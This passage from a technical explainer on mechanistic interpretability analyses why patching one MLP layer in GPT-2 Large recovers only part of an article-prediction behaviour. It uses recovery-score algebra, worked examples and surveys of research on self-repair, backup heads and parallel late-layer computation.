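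Papers differ, however, in what they count as a direct effect. When Wang and colleagues measured the direct effects of attention heads in GPT-2 Small, they held the other attention heads fixed but let later MLPs respond. They found three heads that strongly supported the correct name and two that strongly opposed it, and the measured effects include the later MLPs' responses. Under Wang and colleagues' definition, an effect of MLP 31 that passed through MLP 33 would count as direct. Miller's guess is about MLP 33, so testing it requires the stricter definition from McGrath and colleagues, which also holds later MLPs fixed.

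### Direct and total effects in Chinchilla

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues compared the two effects in a 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. They used multiple-choice questions from six topics of the MMLU benchmark, chosen because the model did well on them. Each question has four options, A to D, and the model has to output the letter of the correct one.

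The model has 5,120 attention heads and 80 MLP layers. For each, they calculated the direct effect on the logit of the correct letter, relative to the average for all four letters. Subtracting the average leaves out components that raise every letter equally, much as the " an" minus " a" difference leaves out components that raise both articles. Over 128 prompts, 45 components supplied 80% of the positive direct effect. They were 32 attention heads and 13 MLPs. (The calculation leaves out components whose effect was consistently negative.)

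Lieberum and colleagues then ran the model on one question and replaced the outputs of all 45 components with those from a run on another question, where a different letter was correct. This recovered most of the model's performance on the question that supplied the outputs. But when they patched the components one at a time, the total effects followed the direct effects "only somewhat".

Head 18 of layer 24 had a much larger total effect than direct effect because most of its influence is indirect. It moves information from the text of the correct answer to the last position, where later heads use it to find the matching letter.

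The two components with the largest direct effects showed the opposite departure, which is more like the result at MLP 31. Their total effects were significantly smaller, and Lieberum and colleagues had no satisfying explanation. They suggested that later parts of the model might calibrate its confidence by weakening logits that are too strong, but did not investigate this. They also mentioned side effects of mixing activations from two prompts, and the fixed scale in the direct calculation. The scale seems the weaker candidate, since they found that patching one component usually changes it little. They warned that zero-ablating components in the last few layers, which supply most of the final scale, may change it more.

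They found the total effects confusing when split by correct letter, and suspected that backup components were distorting the results by compensating for the patched one. Their direct and total effects also use different baselines. The direct effect counts everything a component contributes to the correct letter, whereas the total effect counts only what changes when its output from one question replaces its output from another.

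The success of the joint patch is consistent with the weak results for some single components. Patching all 45 components fixes their outputs, so none of them can change in response to the others. When only one is patched, any later components among the other 44 recompute their outputs from a residual stream that still contains information about the original question. Those outputs may still favour the original answer, or they may counteract the patched signal.

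## The arithmetic of the gap between the two numbers

Because the logit lens shows MLP 31 doing nearly all the work, it is tempting to expect that patching the layer will recover 100% of the preference for " an". That expectation needs five premises:

1. In the apple run, MLP 31 writes more towards " an" than any other layer.
2. That write separates the apple run from the lemon run, where the layer writes nothing similar.
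3. Nothing else separates the two runs.
4. Later layers leave the restored write alone.
5. The final normalisation divides by the same scale in every run.

If all five premises were true, the patch would give the lemon run the apple run's logit difference. The lens graph covers only the apple run, so it is good evidence only for the premise about the largest write. The other premises also concern the lemon run or the patched run. Writing the recovery score as a sum of layer outputs shows what happens when one of the premises is false.

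### Recovery as a sum of writes

Call each layer's direct logit attribution at the position of "picked" its write, with one fixed scale for all runs. Let $c_j$ be the write of component $j$ in the clean run and $k_j$ its write in the corrupted run. The components are the 72 attention and MLP layers, in the order in which they compute. The starting vector depends only on the token "picked" and its position, so it contributes equally to both runs if "apple" and "lemon" take up the same number of tokens. Let $b_0$ stand for that contribution plus the learned bias. Then

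$$\text{clean} = b_0 + \sum_j c_j \qquad\qquad \text{corrupted} = b_0 + \sum_j k_j$$

Now copy the clean output of component $l$ into the corrupted run. Everything before $l$ has already finished computing and still writes $k_j$. Component $l$ writes $c_l$ instead of $k_l$. Each later component $m$ reads a changed residual stream, so its write may change from $k_m$ to $k_m + r_m$, where $r_m$ is its response to the patch:

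$$\text{patched} = b_0 + \sum_{j<l} k_j + c_l + \sum_{m>l} (k_m + r_m)$$

Putting these three lines into the formula for recovery cancels $b_0$ and most of the corrupted writes, leaving

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{(c_l - k_l) + \sum_{m>l} r_m}{\sum_j (c_j - k_j)}$$

The numerator is the patch's total effect, which is the direct effect $c_l - k_l$ plus the responses of later components. McGrath and colleagues measured these responses for ablations. They calculated each later layer's direct effect with and without the ablation, added up the changes, and called the total the compensatory effect.

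A single $r_m$ is harder to interpret than the sum, because later layers also affect one another. If the patch changes the output of attention layer 32, MLP 33 receives that change as well as the new output of MLP 31.

Heimersheim and Nanda prefer to measure in logit differences because a component that always writes +1 along the axis adds 1 to the logit difference whatever the other components do, apart from the effect of normalisation. This fits the formula. They mention an exception for components whose output depends on the logit difference already in the stream, and those components have a nonzero $r_m$.

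Subtracting recovery from 1 gives the shortfall:

$$1 - \text{recovery} = \frac{\sum_{j<l}(c_j - k_j) + \sum_{m>l}(c_m - k_m - r_m)}{\sum_j (c_j - k_j)}$$

Differences between the two runs in earlier layers count in full toward the gap, because the patch comes too late to change them. Differences in later layers count only to the extent that the patch fails to reproduce them.

### What each false premise does

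If MLP 31 also writes some " an" on the lemon prompt ($k_l$), the patch directly adds $c_l - k_l$ rather than the full $c_l$ that the lens credits to the layer. If the runs differed nowhere else and no later layer responded, recovery would still be 100%, because $k_l$ reduces the numerator and the denominator of the recovery score by the same amount. But if other components also differ between the runs, a smaller $c_l - k_l$ gives MLP 31 a smaller share of the total difference.

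*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) proves a related result for an idealised model in which components don't respond to each other. In this model, patching a component changes the output by the difference between its writes in the two runs, whereas ablating it changes the output by the size of its write in one run. Either quantity can be large while the other is small.

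Khemais illustrates this with identical components that each write −0.5 in the corrupted run and +1 in the clean run. With two of them and no other writes, the corrupted run ends at −1 and the clean run at +2. Patching one component raises the corrupted run to +0.5, which changes the model's answer, although the recovery is only 50%. Removing that component's write instead raises the corrupted run only to −0.5, and the answer stays the same. So a recovery of about half can mean that two components contribute equally to the difference between the runs.

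Khemais associates this kind of redundancy with recoveries above 100%, but in the example each of $n$ identical components recovers only $1/n$ of the gap. If later components don't respond to the patch, a recovery above 100% requires the rest of the model to differ between the runs in the opposite direction. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a similar problem with patching sets of components. A set that includes only half of the helpful components but none of the harmful ones can appear to recover the behaviour fully, or more than fully.

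If the runs also differ elsewhere in the model, the premise that nothing else separates them is false, and those differences increase the denominator. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) ranks attention heads by how much their writes along a logit axis change between two conditions. It doesn't assume that these changes add up to the effect of an intervention, because normalisation and the reactions of later components can be nonlinear.

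Those reactions are the $r_m$ terms, and because of them the premise that later layers leave the change alone is false. Khemais's idealised model sets them to zero. Across 39 ablation set-ups in small transformers trained on a synthetic task, the idealised model predicted the altered network less well when an attention head interacted more with the MLP in its own layer (rank correlation −0.83). The first 14 set-ups had seemed to show a clean threshold between good and bad predictions, but it disappeared in the other 25.

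The responses can also depend on the rest of the run. MLP 33 may respond differently to the apple output of MLP 31 when the stream is full of information about lemons than when it is full of information about apples. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) shows that a measured patching effect includes both the component's own effect and interactions like this. These interactions are negligible when the model is almost linear between the original and the patched activation, and they grow with the distance between the two. In GPT-2's circuit for the name task, they hid some components and made others seem more important than they were. Miller and Neo did not report how far apart the apple and lemon outputs of MLP 31 are, so we can't tell how much these interactions affect the 49%.

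If the normalisation scale differs between the runs, the same output contributes a different amount to the logits in each, so the cancellations above are only approximate.

### A worked example

The writes below are invented, and $b_0$ is zero.

| Source of the write | Clean run | Corrupted run | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers before MLP 31 | −0.8 | −1.0 | +0.2 |
| MLP 31 | +1.5 | +0.5 | +1.0 |
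| Layers after MLP 31 | +0.5 | −0.7 | +1.2 |
| Final logit difference | +1.2 | −1.2 | +2.4 |

MLP 31 makes the largest write in the clean run by a clear margin. Direct logit attribution credits it with 1.5, or 125% of the final value of 1.2. But the layer also writes +0.5 in the corrupted run, so the patch directly adds only 1.0 towards closing a gap of 2.4. The rest of the patch's effect depends on how the later layers respond.

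| Combined response of later layers | Patched logit difference | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.2 | 42% |
| +0.18 | −0.02 | 49% |
| +1.2 | +1.0 | 92% |
| −0.5 | −0.7 | 21% |

The 125% is the same in every row because every row uses the same clean run. It is compatible with a recovery anywhere from 21% to 92%.

If the response is +1.2, the later layers write exactly what they write in the apple run. The remaining 8% is the difference of 0.2 in the layers before MLP 31, which the patch cannot remove. If the response is −0.5, the later layers undo half of the change the patch made directly.

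In the row that matches Miller and Neo's 49%, the later layers move towards " an" by 0.18 in response to the patch. The recovery is low because they would need to move by 1.2 to match the apple run. A recovery of 49% is therefore no evidence that anything downstream counteracts MLP 31.

If the two runs ended only 0.6 logits apart, the same response of 0.18 would amount to 30 percentage points instead of about 7, so the score from a single pair of prompts can be unrepresentative. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026), which uses the same recovery formula on models that predict the rank of elliptic curves, averages the score over 200 pairs.

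### A constant push towards " a" cancels

A later layer that always writes " a" does not explain the low recovery. It lowers the patched, clean and corrupted runs by the same amount, so its effect cancels out of the score.

In the example, suppose the layers after MLP 31 write +0.5 in both runs and do not respond to the patch. The clean run still ends at +1.2, but the corrupted run now ends at $-1.0 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 0$, so the gap is 1.2. Patching MLP 31 still adds 1.0, so recovery rises from 42% to 83%. The missing 17% comes entirely from the earlier layers.

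Recovery would still be 83% if the later layers wrote −5 in both runs, even though the model would then strongly prefer " a" on both prompts and the patch would be nowhere near changing its answer.

For Miller's guess about MLP 33 to explain the gap, MLP 33 must write more " a" on the lemon prompt than on the apple prompt, and patching MLP 31 must not remove that difference. If MLP 33 wrote the extra " a" only because MLP 31 did not write " an", patching MLP 31 would also remove the extra " a", and MLP 33 would not contribute to the gap.

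The apple run gives " an" a 64% probability, so the two runs ended more than about 0.58 logits apart. If MLP 33 accounted for the whole missing 51%, the part of its difference that the patch failed to reproduce would have to be more than about 0.3 logits. That is modest next to the jump of roughly 1.5 in the lens graph, so the guess doesn't require an extreme effect from MLP 33. But the runs could be several times further apart, and the required difference would grow with that distance.

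The shortfall could also come entirely from earlier layers. Suppose the later layers write +0.5 in both runs, while the layers before MLP 31 write −0.8 in the clean run and −1.84 in the corrupted run. The gap is then 2.04 and the patch closes 1.0 of it, so recovery is again 49%, even if MLP 33 is completely inactive.

An earlier difference like this is compatible with the lens graph, because the early drift towards " a" might be stronger on the lemon prompt. If attention layer 26 brings in information about the fruit, layers 26 to 30 could also write different amounts in the two runs. A lens graph for the lemon prompt would help to test Miller's view that the fruit matters only at layer 31, because it would show whether the two runs differed before then.

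### Checking the formula where nothing comes later

No components come after the last MLP in a model, so the formula has no $r_m$ terms there. If the formula is right and the scale hardly changes, projecting the difference between the layer's two outputs onto the logit axis should predict the effect of a patch almost exactly.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide this check in *Tool Calling Is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*. They studied how a language model chooses which tool to call, such as a weather service or a web search, for a user's request. They tested Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B on 16 pairs of prompts each, with the prompts in a pair equal in length and identical except for the request. They copied one layer's output from the corrupted run into the clean run and measured how much of the logit gap between the two tools this closed. This is a removing patch, but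 the formula gives the same score in either direction because nothing downstream responds to the change.

When Wu and colleagues copied the last MLP's output at the final token from the corrupted run into the clean run, the average recovery was −0.24 in both models, meaning the patch widened the gap between the two tools. They attributed this to the layer's tendency to lower the score of whichever tool is ahead. Its output alone narrowed the gap in 27 of 32 unpatched runs on Gemma and 30 of 32 on Qwen. In the corrupted run, the leading tool is the wrong one for the clean prompt, so the copied output lowers the score of a tool that was already behind in the clean run.

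In the notation above, the last MLP writes a negative amount in the clean run and a positive amount in the corrupted run, so $c_l - k_l$ is negative. If the scale is fixed, the writes from the rest of the model therefore differ between the runs by about 124% of the gap, and the last MLP cancels the extra 24%. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* recommends logit differences partly because they can reveal components that, like this MLP, have negative effects.

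The projected change had the same sign as the measured change on all 16 pairs in each model. Its median size was 0.98 of the measured change on Gemma and 1.00 on Qwen. Wu and colleagues conclude that the effect runs through the output direction, not the final normalisation. They rebuilt this experiment because the original script was missing from their repository, but the new recoveries of −0.24 and −0.25 were similar to the old ones.

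This is strong support for the direct term, $c_l - k_l$, including when it is negative. It is weaker evidence about GPT-2. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) found that in GPT-2 Small, direct logit attribution differed from the measured direct effect of attention heads by about half that effect's size on average. The check also doesn't show how the eight attention and MLP layers after MLP 31 respond.

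Other patches by Wu and colleagues show how large responses can be. Copying a layer's output at the tokens of the request has no direct effect on the logits at the final token, so any recovery comes entirely from responses. On Gemma, copying layer 0's MLP output closed 34% of the gap. On Qwen, copying either layer 0's attention output or its MLP output closed 99%, although Wu and colleagues caution that this comes close to replacing the request itself.

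Recovery scores for different layers therefore don't have to add up to 100%. MLP 31 scored 49%, but the other layers' scores don't have to add up to 51%. In Qwen, the attention output of layer 24 at the final token also closed 41% of the gap by itself. The high score for MLP 0 in GPT-2 Large may arise in the same way as the layer 0 scores here, with later layers writing most of the signal to the residual stream.

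Wu and colleagues also shifted the whole residual stream at the final token by the difference between the two runs. They left out pairs whose logit differences were less than 1 apart, which avoids dividing by a small gap. Applied about 80% of the way through each of five models, the shift recovered between 83% and 90% of the gap. It includes everything that earlier layers wrote at that position, so the missing 10% to 17% must originate in later attention layers, which can still read the original request at earlier positions.

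If GPT-2 Large is similar, copying its whole stream after MLP 31 would recover far more than 49%. Most of the shortfall would then come from differences already in the stream before MLP 31. Some of these could lie on the logit axis, while others could affect the logits only after a later layer, perhaps MLP 33, reads them and writes " a".

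## Later layers that write on the same logit axis

Any of the eight layers after MLP 31 can write along the axis between " an" and " a". Whether such a write lowers the recovery score depends on where the later layer gets its information.

### Parallel, relay and fixed writes

A parallel layer uses the same information as MLP 31. On the apple prompt, for example, it might read the fruit information that attention layer 26 seems to bring in, and push towards " an" without using MLP 31's output. A relay reads MLP 31's output and passes the signal on. A layer with a fixed write adds the same amount along the axis on every prompt.

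Suppose MLP 31 writes +1 on the apple prompt and 0 on the lemon prompt, a single later layer writes +1 on the apple prompt, and nothing else writes along the axis. The table shows the effect of patching MLP 31's apple output into the lemon run.

| Later layer | Its write in the lemon run | Its write after the patch | Final logit difference: apple, lemon, patched | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
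| Parallel | 0 | 0 | 2, 0, 1 | 50% |
| Relay | 0 | +1 | 2, 0, 2 | 100% |
| Fixed | +1 | +1 | 2, 1, 2 | 100% |

Only the parallel layer leaves a gap, because its write differs between the runs but its response $r_m$ in the recovery formula is zero. A relay's response equals the whole difference between its writes in the two runs, while a fixed write is the same in both. The apple run is the same in every row, so the logit lens would show two steps of +1 in all three cases and could not distinguish them.

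A real layer can read both the fruit and MLP 31's output, in which case the patch restores only part of what that layer writes.

The lens graph rules out some parallel layers. Nearly all the movement towards " an" appeared at MLP 31, so a later layer that added much more " an" on the apple prompt would have produced another visible step, unless something cancelled it. But a parallel layer could write nothing on the apple prompt and −1 on the lemon prompt. The three final values would then be 1, −1 and 0, and recovery would again be 50%. If Miller's guess is right, MLP 33 is a layer of this kind.

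### Comparing years in GPT-2 Small

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, traced a behaviour that several late MLPs produce together. They gave GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers, sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". A sensible next token is a two-digit number above 32. They scored the model by adding up the probabilities of the years after the start year and subtracting the probabilities of the rest, so scores range from −100% to 100%. GPT-2 Small averaged 81.7% over 10,000 sentences.

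They made the corrupted prompts by replacing the last two digits of the start year with "01". Nearly every two-digit year is later than that, so a layer's output on a corrupted prompt carries no information about whether 20 or 40 is the better answer. They patched these outputs into the ordinary run to remove that information, and used path patching to separate each layer's direct and indirect routes to the logits.

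Patching the direct route of each of the 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs in turn had the largest effect for MLPs 8 to 11 and one head in layer 9. These MLPs depend on attention heads in layers 5 to 9, which write the start year to the final position. In the logit lens, that year is the top token for the heads' outputs.

Hanna and colleagues then multiplied each MLP's output by the output matrix to see which years it favoured. They also measured how much performance fell when they patched each MLP's direct or indirect route to the logits.

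| Layer | Lens pattern | Drop from patching the direct route | Drop from patching the indirect route |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP 8 | Tracks the start year, with no preference for later years | 14% | 39% |
| MLP 9 | Favours years after the start year | 28% | 32% |
| MLP 10 | Favours years after the start year | 56% | 16% |
| MLP 11 | Favours roughly the first 50 years after the start year | All of its effect is direct | None, because it is the last layer |

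MLP 8's 39% indirect drop shows that the later MLPs use its output. They transform its signal rather than just repeat it. The logit lens alone would miss this contribution, since nothing in MLP 8's output ranks later years above earlier ones.

MLP 10 is the best match for MLP 31, because it writes the answer late in the model and acts mostly through the direct route. However, MLP 11 also writes that answer. It partly relays MLP 10's output, which accounts for the 16% indirect drop. But Hanna and colleagues found that MLP 11 also depends heavily on MLPs 8 and 9, so it works partly in parallel with MLP 10. If someone restored only MLP 10's output in a "01" run, MLP 11 would still receive "01" signals from MLPs 8 and 9, and would probably write only part of what it writes in the ordinary run. This is a prediction, because Hanna and colleagues did not run that patch.

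The drops can't be used directly in the recovery formula because they come from probabilities, which don't add up across layers the way logits do. The direct drops for MLPs 8, 9 and 10 total 98% even without MLP 11, which also writes part of the answer.

Restoring the components together recovered much more of the behaviour than the single-layer results might suggest. Hanna and colleagues ran nearly the whole model on the "01" prompts and supplied the real start year only along the routes they had identified, through the four MLPs and a handful of attention heads. The model kept 89.5% of its original performance. When they swapped the inputs, giving those routes "01" and everything else the real year, the score fell to −36.6%. They also tested other sets of components of similar size and depth. Performance was very low if a set contained none of the original circuit's heads or none of its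 MLPs. Otherwise it rose with each component the set shared with that circuit.

### Why the comparison takes several layers

No single neuron could compare years on its own. Its output weights are fixed, so the prompt can change how strongly it pushes on the logits, but not the relative push on each year. The correct answer needs a different pattern for each start year, since the logit for 40 should go up when the start year is 32 and down when it is 45. Hanna and colleagues patched the 3,072 neurons in MLP 10 one at a time and found that most had little effect. The ten most important neurons together produced a rough version of greater-than, and the top 100 or 200 produced a sharper one.

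This argument doesn't apply to " an" and " a". When there are only two tokens to choose between, a neuron that writes along one direction can determine the choice on its own by switching on or off, and neuron 892 seems to do roughly that. So the greater-than study gives no reason to expect that GPT-2 Large needs many neurons to choose the article.

One MLP layer could in principle contain enough neurons to make the comparison by itself, but GPT-2 Small divides the work among several layers. MLP 8 mostly prepares information for the others, MLPs 9 and 10 raise the logits of later years, and MLP 11 also limits how long the war is likely to have lasted. All four depend on the attention heads that supply the year. The argument that layers after MLP 31 also contribute rests on this division of work, which could occur even for a choice that one neuron could make.

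The division also changes with the prompt, so a layer that does nothing on one prompt can contribute on a similar one. The same routes gave 98.8% of the original performance on a related task about when an event ended, and 88.9% on another about a price range. On a list of increasing years, they gave only 67.8%. Adding MLP 7 and two more attention heads raised this to 90.3%.

Some neurons in MLP 10 wrote nearly the same output for every start year. The fourth most important one favoured late years whatever the start year was. Its output must have varied somewhat, because otherwise patching it would have had no effect.

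### Same pattern, different size

Hanna and colleagues left the final normalisation out of their lens readings, so they checked the readings in an appendix. They patched the direct routes of the most important MLP 10 neurons and recorded how much each year's logit changed. The results had essentially the same pattern as the lens readings and differed only in magnitude. They report that this method also reproduces their lens results for whole MLPs and attention heads.

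This is reassuring if the question is which tokens a layer favours. It helps less with the 49%, which is a question about magnitude.

### Factual recall as a sum

In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) found parallel writes in a different task. They studied how Pythia-2.8b completes sentences like "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", using 106 prompts about 10 kinds of fact. They argue that the model adds up several independent contributions, each of which helps the right answer but may be too weak or too unspecific to produce it alone.

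They divided the contributions into four groups. Subject heads attend to "Colosseum" and raise the logits of tokens associated with it, such as "Italy" and "Rome". They do this even when the question is about something else, so they raise "basketball" on a prompt about Michael Jordan's nationality. Relation heads attend to "country" and raise many country names. Mixed heads do both, and the MLPs at the last position raise many plausible answers of the right type.

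Direct logit attribution gave subject heads 18% of the correct answer's logit, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLPs 30%. These figures leave out several components that pushed against the answer. To check that the groups mattered, Chughtai and colleagues ablated each group's direct path to the logits. For questions about which country a landmark is in, this raised the model's loss by 207% for the MLPs, 250% for the subject heads, 375% for the mixed heads and 710% for the relation heads. They conclude that every group matters for every kind of fact, but the effects varied widely. Ablating the subject heads' direct path raised the loss by only 17% for questions about sports, and ablating the relation heads' raised it by 11% for questions about nutrients.

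The MLPs' contribution hardly depended on the subject. They raised the logits of many countries by about the same amount whether the sentence was about the Colosseum or the Eiffel Tower. If someone patched between those two prompts and measured the logit of "Italy" minus the logit of "France", the MLPs would add roughly the same amount to that difference in both runs, so their contribution would nearly cancel out of the recovery score. They would still account for 30% of the logit in the attribution. The relation heads' contribution would mostly cancel too, since Chughtai and colleagues found that these heads' outputs barely depend on the subject in this model.

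Chughtai and colleagues illustrate their idea with an imaginary model that decides whether a number is divisible by 6. One component adds 1 to the logit for "true" if the number is divisible by 2, and another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3. A constant bias of 1.5 towards "false" means the model answers "true" only when both components contribute. The model has two parallel writes and one fixed write, so we can calculate some recovery scores for it.

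If the clean input is 6 and the corrupted input is 7, the logit difference between "true" and "false" is +0.5 on the clean run and −1.5 on the corrupted run. Restoring only the component that tests for 2 raises the corrupted run's logit difference to −0.5, so recovery is 50% and the answer is still "false". If the corrupted input is 9 instead, the component that tests for 3 is already active, so the corrupted run starts at −0.5 and the same patch recovers 100%. The constant push has no effect on either score. The component that tests for 2 contributes the same amount in both cases, and the scores differ because the component that tests for 3 differs between the clean and corrupted runs only when the corrupted input is 7.

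Chughtai and colleagues speculate that models spread their work out like this because several shallow computations are easier to learn than one long chain, and because a small push towards wrong answers does little harm if the right answer still ends up well ahead. Further training can add more parallel writes. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 Small on the name task and found that one backup attention head began writing the correct name directly, with its logit attribution rising from 0.4 to 1.8.

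These results do not identify a parallel layer after MLP 31. The components that Chughtai and colleagues examined individually were mostly attention heads, and they summed the MLP outputs across layers. Their results make it plausible that GPT-2 Large has more than one source of evidence for the article, but an apple and a lemon differ in only one relevant way, so separate components may have less to contribute.

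### Late layers across whole models

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) measured how much late layers depend on one another, without focusing on a particular task. They deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in several models, including GPT-2 Large. The models kept 72% to 95% of their original top predictions. Changing the first layer severely damaged their predictions, while the middle layers tolerated both deletion and swapping well.

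If a layer mainly relayed its neighbour's signal, running it before that neighbour should destroy its contribution. Swapping neighbouring middle layers did less harm than deleting them, which suggests that many do not strictly depend on each other's output. Swapping the last two layers ruined the predictions of some models, but the GPT-2 models largely kept theirs. This fits parallel writes better than relays, although matching top predictions is a coarse measure because a model could keep its top prediction after losing half of its lead over the next token.

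Lad and colleagues also counted prediction neurons, whose output weights strongly raise the logits of a small set of tokens, and suppression neurons, whose output weights strongly lower those of another small set. Prediction neurons appear around the middle of a model, are most common about 85% of the way through, and then become rarer. Suppression neurons outnumber them in the last few layers. In a 36-layer model, MLP 31 is close to the peak for prediction neurons, and MLP 33 is where suppression neurons become more common. This is only a trend across models, and it doesn't show which tokens the neurons in MLP 33 affect.

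They proposed that prediction neurons work as an ensemble. To test this, they trained simple classifiers on neuron activations in GPT-2 XL to predict whether the next token would end in "-ing". Classifiers that used several prediction neurons did better than those that used any one neuron, and sometimes beat the model's own predictions. So the information was spread over many neurons. But a classifier can succeed using information that the model doesn't use, so the result doesn't show that each neuron contributed to the model's answer.

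Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured the dependence between layers more directly. They skipped one layer of Llama 3.1 70B at a time and recorded how much the output of every later layer changed. If $u_l$ is the output of layer $l$ in the normal run and $\bar{u}_l$ its output after the skip, their measure is

$$\frac{\lVert u_l - \bar{u}_l \rVert}{\lVert u_l \rVert}$$

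They took the largest value over all positions and prompts so that a rare but strong dependence would still show up. Skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed later layers considerably. Skipping one in the second half had little effect on later layers but affected the model's prediction about as much as skipping one in the first half. They concluded that the later layers do important but mostly independent work.

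This is close to the definition of parallel writes. The logit lens prediction also began to match the model's final answer around the middle layers, where layers started to reinforce what was already in the residual stream instead of erasing it. Csordás and colleagues interpret the second half of the model as refining an existing prediction. If MLP 31 and the layers after it work the same way, restoring MLP 31 would leave the other layers' contributions mostly unchanged.

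Their results may not fully apply here. Most come from ten maths problems, and the experiments skipped attention and MLP together, so the response of a single MLP could be larger or smaller. They also measured the change in the whole output vector, but the choice of article depends on only one direction out of thousands, so a small overall response could still matter if it points along the logit axis. Finally, the last few layers were an exception to part of the pattern because their outputs grew relative to the residual stream, and the layers after MLP 31 are the last few in GPT-2 Large.

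Newer work mostly supports the general picture. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) found the same underuse of later layers in Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, including versions trained to follow instructions or reason at length. It used the logit lens and the similarity between layer outputs and the residual stream, and called for better-validated measures. The measures it used can show that a layer reinforces a prediction, but not whether it does so as a parallel layer or as a relay.

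*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) proposes that the overlap arises because many similar layers each make a noisy estimate and the model averages them. This would explain why the part of a language model's loss that depends on depth falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers. If the layers write in parallel like this, restoring one would restore only its share of the average. But the evidence for averaging comes from trends across models, and the paper does not identify what any layer writes on a given prompt. The explanation also allows for groups of layers with different functions, with averaging inside each group.

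The pattern may not be specific to text. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) found that skipping late layers in protein language models often barely changed the remaining computation, although this was less clear in ESM3. Protein sequences have no grammatical articles, so this result is at most evidence about the architecture.

But late layers sometimes change the answer, not just its probability. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) compared the logit lens's top token at each layer with the model's final prediction. The top tokens at early layers tended to be common ones, and later layers replaced about 60% to 80% of those early predictions. The apple prompt fits this pattern fairly well, since " a" is the more common article and the preference for it lasted until MLP 31.

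## Later layers that oppose or offset the change

A later layer can also respond to a patch by writing in the opposite direction. Most of the evidence for this comes from ablation. When researchers remove a component, later components often change in ways that offset part of the loss, which is called self-repair. This can happen because a component that normally contributes little starts contributing more, or because a component that was suppressing the signal suppresses it less once the signal is weaker. The second mechanism matters more for a restoring patch because it should also work in reverse, with a stronger signal causing more suppression.

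### Backup heads and copy suppression

Wang and colleagues found both kinds in GPT-2 Small's circuit for the name task. When they ablated the three name movers, the heads that strongly support the correct name, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads had started writing that name. They called the eight strongest of these backup name movers. Before the ablation, four of the eight already behaved much like name movers, while the others copied both names equally or followed the wrong one.

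*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explained how the two heads that oppose the correct name work. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of GPT-2 Small predict a second "love". Head 7 in layer 10 attends to the first "love" and lowers that token's logit, which makes "war" more likely. Keeping only this mechanism preserved 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions over ordinary text.

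Ablating the name movers leaves the two suppressing heads with less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues measured how much the ablation changed each later head's output, and these two heads accounted for 39% of the total repair. The backup heads, by contrast, attend less to a name when the name movers write it, so ablating the name movers increases that attention.

The logit lens shows little of what triggers the backup heads. When McDougall and colleagues removed the part of the name movers' signal that lies along the correct name's output vector, most backup heads wrote roughly the same amount as before, so they must be responding to something else in the signal.

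Copy suppression in this strict form can't act on " an" in the lemon prompt, because " an" doesn't appear earlier in the text. It could act on " a", which comes before "pear" in the first sentence. If patching MLP 31 weakened the prediction of " a", a copy suppression head would suppress " a" less, and the logit difference would move back towards " a". Miller and Neo did not look for a head like this.

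### Whole layers in Chinchilla

McGrath and colleagues found similar behaviour in their 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model when they ablated one layer at a time on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played.

In one example from "The Hydra Effect", ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 raise the answer's logit much more, while the other attention layers barely changed. The paper calls this compensation the Hydra effect. Many of the late MLPs had been lowering the answer's logit, and after the ablation they lowered it less.

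At middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. So if removing an attention layer directly lowered the logit by 1, the final drop would be only about 0.3. The responses were also roughly linear. At attention layer 23 of 32, a straight line relating the ablated layer's direct effect to the later layers' response explained 92% of the variance. Nearly all of the response there came from MLPs suppressing less, but attention layers contributed more when the ablated layer was earlier in the model.

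The takeover finding therefore applies to attention layers. It gives little reason to expect MLP 33 to back up MLP 31, but it does make suppression by MLP 33 plausible. However, MLP 31 is later in its model than layer 23 is in Chinchilla, and McGrath and colleagues found that the last layers have little effect beyond their direct effect on the logits, because few layers remain to respond.

Wang and colleagues had suggested that backup heads arise from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network. DeepMind trained this Chinchilla model without dropout, so dropout can't be a necessary cause.

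### Single heads on ordinary text

Removing a whole layer is a large change, and factual prompts are a narrow kind of text. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated one attention head at a time on ordinary text, using up to a million tokens for each model. They used resample ablation, with unrelated text as the source, and measured

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

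where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If the ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3.

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in many later heads across several model families, but it was incomplete on average and varied widely from token to token. For some tokens, the later response was larger than the head's original effect, so the model did better without the head. For some heads in Pythia-410M, the size of the direct effect barely predicted how much the logit would change. They concluded that self-repair was "unlikely to have a single clear mechanistic explanation". Part of the self-repair came from the final normalisation, not from later components.

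A few MLP neurons in later layers did much of the repair. In Llama-7B, for example, a head in layer 30 was ablated on the tokens where its direct effect was largest. In more than 40% of these cases, a single neuron in the last MLP, which has 11,008 neurons, made up for at least 10% of that effect. Repair was similarly concentrated in GPT-2 Small.

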